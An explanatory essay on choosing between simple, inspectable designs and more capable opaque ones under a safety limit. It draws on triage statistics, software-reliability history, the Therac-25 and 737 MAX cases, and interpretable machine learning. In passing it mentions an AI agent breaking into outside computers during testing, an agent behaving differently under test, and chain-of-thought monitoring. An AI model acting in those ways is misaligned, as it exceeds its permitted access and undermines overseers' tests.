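# Choosing between simple, inspectable AI designs and more capable opaque ones under safety constraints

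## What makes an AI system simple, inspectable or opaque?

People who build AI systems often have to choose between a design that others can read, check and repair and one that performs better but that nobody fully understands. A hospital faces this choice when it picks a tool for ranking patients by risk, and an AI company faces it when it chooses the architecture of a new language model. Usually a regulator, a customer or the builder's own safety staff also requires evidence that the system will fail no more often than a stated rate. A system may fail very rarely even though the people responsible for it have no way to show this.

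### Models, language models and agents

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets, and only to a small degree from instructions that a programmer wrote. The training procedure repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Most large models are neural networks, in which layers of small arithmetic units pass numbers to the next layer and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Anyone with the weights file can read every number in it, but this seldom helps them understand the model, because a single weight hardly ever corresponds to a fact or rule that a person would recognise.

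A language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, then train it further so that its continuations are useful answers. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are in ordinary words, but much of the computation still happens inside the network. Designs with recurrent depth do more of it there, because they pass the internal state through the same layers several times before producing any text.

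A system's monitorability is how reliably an overseer can tell what the system is doing from its reasoning, its actions and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes a way to measure this. It found that monitoring the chain of thought works better than monitoring actions alone, and that the most capable current models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

An agent is a language model inside a software loop. The software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a patient database. The model writes out which tool to use and how, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the task is finished. An agent's behavior therefore depends on both the model's weights and the surrounding software, above all on which tools the software provides.

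### Few parts and readable parts

A system is simple if it has few parts and few interactions between them. It is inspectable if a competent person can find out, from the system itself, why it does what it does. It is opaque if nobody can do this in practice, even with full access to the code and the weights. A system can be simple or inspectable without being both, though people tend to confuse the two properties because some systems, such as six rules on a sheet of paper, have both.

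A car can be steered by a single network that engineers have trained to turn the camera image directly into a steering angle. This is an end-to-end system, meaning that it has no separately specified stages and so no interfaces between stages where errors can arise. Although the network may have a billion weights, it counts as one part here because engineers design, test and replace it as a whole rather than weight by weight. Even with only one part, nobody can tell by inspecting the system why the car turned left.

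A pipeline of a hundred written rules is inspectable but not simple. Each rule is a sentence, and a patient reader can follow any single case from beginning to end. But a hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and the two rules in any pair might contradict each other or give a different result when their order changes.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. The hundred rules are decomposable, but hardly anyone could simulate them all. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*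 (2020) likewise observes that a person cannot work out the decision of a large collection of simple rules by thought alone.

No family of models is inherently inspectable. Lipton argued that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who want readable trees therefore have to keep them small, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) did so by capping the depth of its standard decision trees. Even a small model can be misread. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights are easy to see, but Lipton warned that their meaning can be unclear. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

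The words "from the system itself" in the definition exclude the common practice of training a second, readable model to imitate an opaque model's outputs and presenting it as an explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases explains the other 10% incorrectly, and even when the two agree, they may have reached the same output by relying on different inputs.

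Rudin also used "black box" for both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret. The two are better kept apart here. A secret formula may be readable to its owner, in which case publishing it lets outsiders read it too, but publishing the weights of a large network does not make the network any less opaque.

### Upkeep, audit, handling and the limit on risk

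Maintainability is how easily people can correct or change a system without breaking something else. A hospital that finds a wrong number in a scoring sheet can change that number and work out which patients the change affects. Developers normally correct a neural network by training it again, which shifts many weights at once, so they then have to test behaviour they didn't intend to change.

Auditability is how well an outsider can check claims about a system against evidence. In a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, the UK AI Security Institute describes such checks on advanced AI before deployment, during use, and after an incident. Auditability depends only partly on design. An opaque system whose developer keeps full logs and admits outside testers may be easier to audit than a readable one whose owner gives outsiders no access.

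Handling safety is how safe a system is for the people who build, test, store, move or service it, as distinct from its safety in normal use. An explosive charge, for example, can work reliably in a quarry and still be dangerous to the workers who pack it. An AI agent that breaks into outside computers while its developers are still testing it would also be a failure of handling safety.

A safety constraint is a limit on risk that builders must show a design meets before anyone considers its performance. Builders then use capability, meaning how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks, to choose only among the designs shown to meet that limit, however capable the others are.

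### One triage desk, built four ways

Suppose a hospital wants software for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The software would mark each new patient as "see now" or "can wait", and a checker has to approve the software. The details below are invented, except where a source is named.

The simplest design is a point score. The nurse answers six yes-or-no questions about signs such as low blood pressure and confusion. Each "yes" adds a fixed number of points, and patients who score above a threshold go straight in. Six questions allow only 64 combinations of answers, so the checker can print them all and go through the verdicts with a senior doctor. She can't tell from the sheet whether the points suit the patients who actually come in, so she needs data to check that.

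Having fewer entries makes a model easier to read and also leaves less room for typing errors. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin pointed out that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. With six entries, the same error rate would affect about 6% of forms.

Suppose the hospital prefers boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a number. Boosting trains hundreds of small trees in turn, each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Any one tree is easy to read, but 500 trees with 16 end points each contain 8,000 numbers, and each patient's score is the sum of 500 of them. The checker can confirm that the same patient always gets the same score, and she can measure the error rate on past cases.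 She may also be able to verify some properties for all patients if the designers have constrained the model, for example so that the estimated risk never falls as the breathing rate rises.

A checker will have more difficulty finding a mistake that nobody has thought of. Lipton recounts a case, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model for triage, they would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Any doctor who read "asthma: minus two points" on a scoring sheet would notice the error. In boosted trees, the same pattern may be spread across dozens of trees, and the checker finds it only if she thinks to change the asthma entry and compare the scores.

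The third version is a fixed sequence of language-model calls, with ordinary code passing the text between them. One call turns the nurse's free-text note into a form, another compares the form with the hospital's written guideline, and a last one picks the level of urgency. The sequence is inspectable because the checker can read every instruction and every intermediate text. If the note mentions chest pain and the form does not, she knows which call went wrong and can test it separately. But each call is itself opaque, so she cannot find out from the weights why it dropped the chest pain, or which other wordings would have the same effect.

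In the most capable version, the hospital gives an agent the goal of sorting the waiting room and tools to open records, order blood tests and page a doctor, and the agent chooses the steps. The code around the model may well be shorter than in the fixed sequence, since one loop does everything, so the agent is simple if we count only designed parts. But with ten tools and eight steps, there are a hundred million possible orders of tool use, and what the model writes in each request can also vary. The checker can verify permissions. If the software has no tool for discharging patients, the agent cannot discharge anyone through the software. She can also read the log of actions and the chain of thought afterwards, but she cannot list what the agent will do next week.

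### How reading can take the place of tests

Numbers, again invented, make it clearer what inspectability is worth under a safety constraint. The system fails when it marks a patient who needs immediate care as "can wait". The hospital will accept at most 1 failure in 1,000 patients, and it wants evidence at the usual 95% confidence level.

Suppose that testers run a design on n patients and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

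(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for more than 30 patients, to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single death or complication. A clean series shows that the risk is probably below some figure. It never shows that the risk is zero.

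Now let the hospital test an opaque design, say the boosted trees, on 1,000 patients without a failure. The bound is 3 in 1,000, three times the limit, and the hospital refuses the design. This may look harsh, and the design may in truth be excellent. If its real failure rate were 1 in 10,000, it would produce exactly such a clean record about nine times out of ten. The difficulty is that a design with a failure rate of 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, would also come through clean about one time in seven, and the hospital cannot tell which of the two it has. More tests would settle the matter. The documentation of reliability, a software package for this kind of calculation, gives 2,995 failure-free tests as the number needed to show 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, close to the 3,000 of the rule of three. (A limit of one in a billion would call for some three billion.)

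The inspectable design is the point score. The checker and her doctors go through the combinations and satisfy themselves that the verdict is safe for those that cover 90% of arrivals. The remaining 10% are patients with missing or borderline measurements, and reading the score can't show whether its verdict is safe for them. So the testers take all 1,000 test patients from this group, and again see no failure. This puts the bound on the failure rate within the group at 3 in 1,000. Because the group is a tenth of all patients, the bound for the whole hospital is 0.3 in 1,000, and the design passes. Applying the rule to part of a population is ordinary practice in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives age and gender groups as examples.

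Reading the design helps because the testers can then concentrate their tests on the doubtful tenth of patients. If they had drawn their 1,000 patients from all arrivals, only about 100 would have belonged to that tenth. The bound would then have been 3 in 100 within that group and 3 in 1,000 for the hospital, no better than for the opaque design.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent of one another and representative of future patients. This assumption fails if the hospital starts to receive a different population, or if an agent behaves differently under test. The calculation also assumes that the doubtful group stays at or below a third of arrivals, because beyond that the same 1,000 tests would no longer be enough to meet the limit. Finally, it assumes that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers,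 advises reviewers to ask of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were and how long the researchers followed the patients. For example, a tester who closes a patient's file the same evening would miss a failure if the patient was wrongly told to wait and collapsed later, after going home.

Above all, the checker and her doctors must be right about the 90% of patients they declared safe. The doubtful tenth accounts for 0.3 of the 1 failure allowed per 1,000 patients, which leaves 0.7 for everyone else. They can therefore be wrong about at most roughly 1 in 1,300 of the patients they declared safe, and none of the 1,000 tests covers those patients. They might misread the system, which is unlikely with six questions but considerably more likely with a hundred interacting rules. They might also read the system perfectly but be mistaken about the medicine, and a simple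 design doesn't protect against that. To confirm their judgement by testing alone, the hospital would need nearly 3,900 cases from the 90% without a failure, more than the opaque design needed in total.

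## Why do safety engineers prefer simple designs, and when does simplicity mislead them?

Engineers who build aircraft controls, reactor protection systems and secure computers have long faced the same problem as the hospital. They must show that a system will almost never fail, but they cannot test it for long enough to do so, so they inspect the design instead. This is largely why they prefer simple designs. If a short design contains a fatal mistake, people have a fair chance of finding it before the design goes into service.

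### Flaws that normal use does not reveal

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting stored data from unauthorized access. The first, "economy of mechanism", is to keep a protection mechanism as simple and small as possible. They argued that ordinary use does not reveal flaws that allow unauthorized access, because ordinary users do not try improper routes to the data. Someone has to read the software line by line and examine the hardware to find these flaws, and Saltzer and Schroeder held that this works only if the design is small.

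"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" offered its design principles as lessons of experience, since nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws. Penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all shown that users could write programs to access data they had no permission to see.

Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who invented the Quicksort sorting method, also came to prefer simple designs after one of his own projects failed. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) described a software project he ran in the 1960s for the computer maker Elliott Brothers. Nobody had added up how much memory the parts would need. The new compiler, which translates program text into machine code, processed two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the old one. The company abandoned the project after more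 than thirty man-years of work. A senior manager told Hoare that he had let his programmers do things he did not understand himself. Hoare at first thought the manager was out of touch, but later decided he was right. From then on he allowed nothing he did not understand, and his group recovered within a year.

Hoare concluded that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. He thought the simple way was far more difficult. He also urged his audience to keep Ada, a large programming language that the US Department of Defense was sponsoring, out of nuclear power stations and missiles until someone had removed some of its features. His evidence was mostly about software that was late, ran slowly or was never delivered, not about accidents. Engineers later wrote much aircraft software in Ada, often in restricted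 subsets of the language, which is close to what he had asked for.

### Three billion hours

Two papers from 1993 made the case for simplicity more precise by calculating how little engineers can establish by testing when the permitted failure rate is very low. The most often quoted limit is for civil airliners, which must have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not consider this limit too strict, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

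The calculation needs a model of how software fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, assumed that a program receives K inputs an hour and that each input has the same small chance p of triggering a fault. T hours without a failure then count as KT failure-free tests, and the rule of three from the hospital example puts the 95% upper bound on p at about 3/(KT). The hourly failure rate is Kp, so its upper bound is about 3/T, regardless of K.

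To show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. Testing ten units at once would still take about 34,000 years, and Butler and Finelli remarked that testers can rarely afford more than ten such systems.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same order of magnitude with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the system and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for T hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another T. After a thousand hours without a failure, this observer should therefore give even odds on the next thousand, but has very little evidence about the next million. To reach even odds on a million hours after a thousand hours of tests, an observer must have been nearly that confident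 before the tests began, and that earlier confidence needs its own justification.

Repairing each fault as it appears does not close the gap. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then the count of failure-free operating time has to start again.

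These results have exceptions. Butler and Finelli showed that 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that receives only one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. This doesn't help designers of flight control systems, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, granted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing possible. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the means of checking each of the program's answers. They also denied ever having set one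 numerical ceiling for all software. They thought it absurd to hold a nuclear protection system, which may in principle be a few lines of code, to the same limit as a national air traffic control network.

### What inspection and proof can add

Regulators of civil aircraft responded by leaving software faults out of the one-in-a-billion requirement and asking developers for good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this means requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that cannot establish it. Others hoped to use formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its written specification. A NASA web page on formal methods argued that engineers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use these methods, because nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

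Johnson and Butler warned in *Design for Validation* that proof is tractable only if the designers built the system with proof in mind, and that reliability analysis is tractable only if few components interact and their failures combine in simple ways. Littlewood and Strigini counted simple design among the few sources of confidence beyond testing, along with small changes to designs that have already earned trust.

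They were sceptical about how far this goes. A proof may contain an error, and it covers a description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. In 1993 they thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said there were no such cases yet. In 2011 they complained that, although the tools had improved, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses in support of extremely low accident rates are "so often wrong". A simple design lets engineers gather stronger evidence than tests alone, but no one has shown how to turn that evidence into a trustworthy figure of one in a billion.

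### Complexity that comes with the task

Engineers keep building complicated designs even though simple ones are much easier to check. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2009), trouble developing spacecraft software led the agency to look into this. The resulting *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (March 2009), edited by Daniel Dvorak of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated that flight software was growing roughly tenfold every ten years. Missions had become more ambitious, and engineers had moved functions from hardware into software, which adds almost no weight and which controllers can change after launch.

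Dvorak's team distinguished essential complexity, which comes from what the mission requires, from incidental complexity, which comes from the designers' choices. A lander that must find a safe spot on unfamiliar ground needs software for judging terrain, however well the code is written. When two teams write incompatible versions of the same function, they add complexity that the mission doesn't need. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Impact of Complexity in Software Models*, a report on safety-critical systems such as avionics and medical devices, makes the same distinction and predicts that reducing avoidable complexity would lower certification and maintenance costs.

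A designer can make one component simpler by moving its work elsewhere, which may not make the whole system simpler. If a spacecraft's software has no automatic response to a fault, the people in the control room need a procedure for it, and they may have only minutes to carry it out. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that rebuilding software as hardware may not make validation any easier if the required function is equally complex in both versions.

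### The Therac-25 and the 737 MAX

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. Without the target in place, that beam would severely burn the patient. On the earlier Therac-20, independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the machine if its parts were out of position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died.

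Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), traced two of the software faults. If an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within about eight seconds, the machine could miss the correction and set itself up partly for X-rays and partly for the intended treatment. The other fault was in a counter that returned to zero every 256th time the program added one to it. When the counter was at zero, the program skipped a check on the position of the equipment. The Therac-20's software also contained the first fault, but its interlocks prevented anything worse than a blown fuse.

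The Therac-25 was the simpler machine if you counted only physical parts, but its safety now depended on the timing of several tasks running at once in a computer, which is much harder to examine than a switch. The manufacturer's safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification. The arithmetic in the 1993 papers implies that nobody could have run enough tests to support that number. The principle of economy of mechanism would have favoured the interlock, which any technician could understand and test.

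The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for the preference for simple designs, because the simpler version of the safety function was the dangerous one. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS. When a small vane on the side of the fuselage indicated too steep an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. An early version also required high acceleration before it activated, but Boeing removed that condition when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

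On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the angle-of-attack vane that MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The weakness in MCAS could be noticed by reading the design, without a billion hours of tests. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the 737 MAX (2020). But Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a false activation and counteract it within seconds, and reading the design could not confirm an assumption about people. In the revised version, which the US aviation regulator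 approved in November 2020, MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. This version is safer than the original, even though it has more inputs, more rules and more ways to be in an unusual state.

### What redundancy buys and what it costs

To see why, suppose each vane reads falsely high on 1 flight in 100,000, an invented figure. With one vane, MCAS acts on a false reading equally often. With two vanes and a comparison, it does so only if both go wrong on the same flight and by a similar amount, which would happen on fewer than 1 flight in 10 billion if the vanes failed independently. But a fault in either vane now switches MCAS off, which happens on about 2 flights in 100,000. The designers also have to decide how much disagreement between the vanes to tolerate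 and what to tell the pilots, and they can get either decision wrong.

Most of the benefit of redundancy depends on components failing independently. In 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan after two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at the same angle, which disabled the automatic protection against stalling. Butler and Finelli considered independence a reasonable assumption for physical failures of computers with separate housings and power supplies, but rejected it for design mistakes. In their example, three teams each write a version of a program, the versions run once a second, and the system follows the majority vote. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of system failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in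 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that this can happen even if the programmers don't copy one another, because some inputs are harder than others. If one team gets an input wrong, the next team is more likely to get it wrong too. They still accepted that several versions are more reliable than one, though by much less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest.

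In 1963 Hoare proposed letting programmers use variables without declaring their names first, which would have made programs shorter. His colleagues on the language committee refused, because the repetition lets a compiler catch mistakes that would be very expensive to find later. Hoare came to agree that this was worth having longer programs. The repetition is useful because the compiler checks it automatically and a person can see at once what the check does. A second sensor is useful for the same reasons if there is a plain rule for what happens when the two sensors disagree. Its value becomes doubtful when there are so many rules for combining, overriding and switching off sensors that nobody can follow them.

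### Are accidents in complex systems inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), thought that some industries had permanently passed this point. He described systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time or room to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, however careful its staff are.

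Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators, misled about how much water the reactor held, cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that extra safety devices are a poor remedy, since each one adds parts that can interact and may tempt managers to run the plant closer to its limits. He recommended that society abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

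Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than this theory predicted. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described air traffic control centres and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. When work there becomes dangerous, decisions pass from senior officers to whoever knows most about the problem. Staff train constantly, watch one another's work, and report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. On this view, the people around a machine can make its operation reliable even when its design does not guarantee this.

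The Berkeley group had picked organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show how often others adopt the same habits and fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation and so seemed to support the optimists. He found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, operators of a radar that the military had added to its warning network as an emergency measure reported a missile launch from Cuba. Someone had been running a training tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. But Perrow's theory doesn't predict when an accident must occur, so a long clean record can never refute it, and his advice to abandon a technology is of little use to an engineer choosing between two designs.

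Leveson and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), questioned whether the Berkeley cases were counterexamples. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. Airspace designers deliberately loosened the coupling, even though they could not reduce the number of aircraft or the ways in which their paths might cross. But wider gaps between arrivals mean that a runway handles fewer flights an hour.

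## How much performance does an inspectable model give up?

Designers who choose an inspectable model may have to give up some performance, and how much depends mostly on the kind of data. The loss is usually small, and sometimes zero, for tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age or blood pressure. For language, it has so far been very large.

### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the scores as AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, a neural network scored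 0.86 and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, scored 0.77. The network therefore ranked 9 more of every 100 such pairs correctly. On a second set of patients, its lead was only about 0.02.

The project team still chose logistic regression. Another method, which learns readable if-then rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, the mistake Lipton recounted, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The team assumed that the network had picked up the same pattern. They could have repaired that, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs, but they rejected the network because they could not find out which other such patterns it contained. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially intensive care, the network might have rated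 pregnancy as protective, and these women might have been sent home. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but there the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set, which has 14,199 patients and 46 inputs for each. They used a generalized additive model, which has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

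Each x is one input, such as age, and each f is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data. The function g converts a probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An additive model can also show that risk stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. A doctor can read that curve on its own because the other inputs don't change it.

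A refinement called GA2M adds a few terms that each depend on two inputs and can be viewed as a coloured map. It first fits the single curves, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining error. Here it kept 10 pairs, so the whole model can be shown in 56 pictures. Caruana and colleagues compared it with other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The AUC scores were as follows.

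| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

GA2M came first on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. It beat logistic regression on pneumonia by 0.014, most of the old neural network's lead of roughly 0.02 on these patients. The case is less conclusive than its fame suggests because the network's larger lead, 0.09, was on the other set of patients. The 2015 comparison does not cover that set, so a readable model might have lost more there.

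One of the 56 pictures showed asthma lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues pointed out that a doctor can delete this term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, probably because these patients, too, get care sooner. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk on this work, the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, and the researchers recognised these patterns only when they saw the additive model. So the project team had been right to suspect further errors. The heart rate curve also showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

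Redrawing a curve takes medical judgement, since the data can't show how asthma patients would fare without intensive care. Deleting the asthma term may leave traces of the same pattern in related inputs, such as wheezing. Either change will usually lower the measured AUC, because the test patients with asthma received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Some of the lost accuracy came from predicting who was treated well, and a hospital should not want that accuracy.

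### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin argued in 2018 that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. The claim was about structured data with meaningful inputs, where neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or short rule lists once the data is well prepared. Rudin criticised a widely reproduced chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling steadily as models become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units, and it is not based on any data.

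Many comparisons also set a modern network against an old method of building decision trees. CART, from 1984, chooses one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have given a better tree overall. Newer algorithms search for the model that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules or end points).

The number λ is the penalty for each added rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard and was mostly infeasible in 1984. Rudin reported that the CORELS algorithm solved one real case in under a minute.

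Rudin's practical argument came from work on predicting which manholes in New York City's electricity network would catch fire or explode. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the records, some of which went back to the nineteenth century. Correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. This evidence comes from one project, and no second team worked on an opaque model with the same data, engineers and time.

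### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

If simple models do well on so many tables, there should be a reason. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, offer one based on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. Let F be all the models under consideration, L(f) the average error of a model f, and f* the best model in F. The Rashomon set for a small margin ε is

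R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

that is, every model whose error is within ε of the best. The larger this set is, the better the chance that it contains a model a person can read.

The set of models with nearly equal accuracy tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that identical inputs can lead to different results. Two people with the same credit history may take out the same loan, and one repays while the other loses a job and defaults. No model using only those inputs can predict which one will default. Suppose the best possible accuracy is about 72%, and an analyst tests a model on 1,000 people. The 95% margin of error on its score is nearly 3 percentage points either way, and many different models will fall within that margin. If a model could reach 99.9%, the margin would be about 0.2 points, and far fewer models would fall within it.

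Noisy data also lead analysts to choose simpler models. A very flexible model fits the noise in its training data and does badly on new cases, so the analyst switches to a simpler family of models, in which a larger fraction perform close to the best. Semenova (2024), in *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, calls this fraction the Rashomon ratio and shows that noisier data make it larger, given how practitioners normally train models.

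A large enough set of good models includes a simple one if every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ, as a deep decision tree often resembles a shallow tree with the same main questions. If we treat the good complicated models as a region, any ball of radius δ that fits inside it must contain a simple model, because one lies within δ of the ball's centre. So there are at least as many simple good models as non-overlapping balls that fit in the region. The argument fails if the region is too small to hold even one ball, or if the simple models are not close to the complicated ones.

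Rudin and colleagues compare readable and opaque models on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO had run a contest for explaining opaque models because the organisers assumed that no readable model would be as accurate. In predicting who would default on a loan, a random forest was right 69.7% of the time, boosted trees 72.3%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and logistic regression 73.1%. A readable additive model scored highest, at 73.8%, but each figure is uncertain by about two points, so the order means little. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds.

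These equally good models relied on different information. When the researchers scrambled an outside credit score in the data, the boosted trees' error rose by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised logistic regression's error by 23% and left the additive model's unchanged. A bank can therefore read one of these models to see how it arrives at its score, but could be badly wrong if it takes the model as an explanation of why people default.

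### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known example in this debate is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting re-arrest. Rudin compared it with a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

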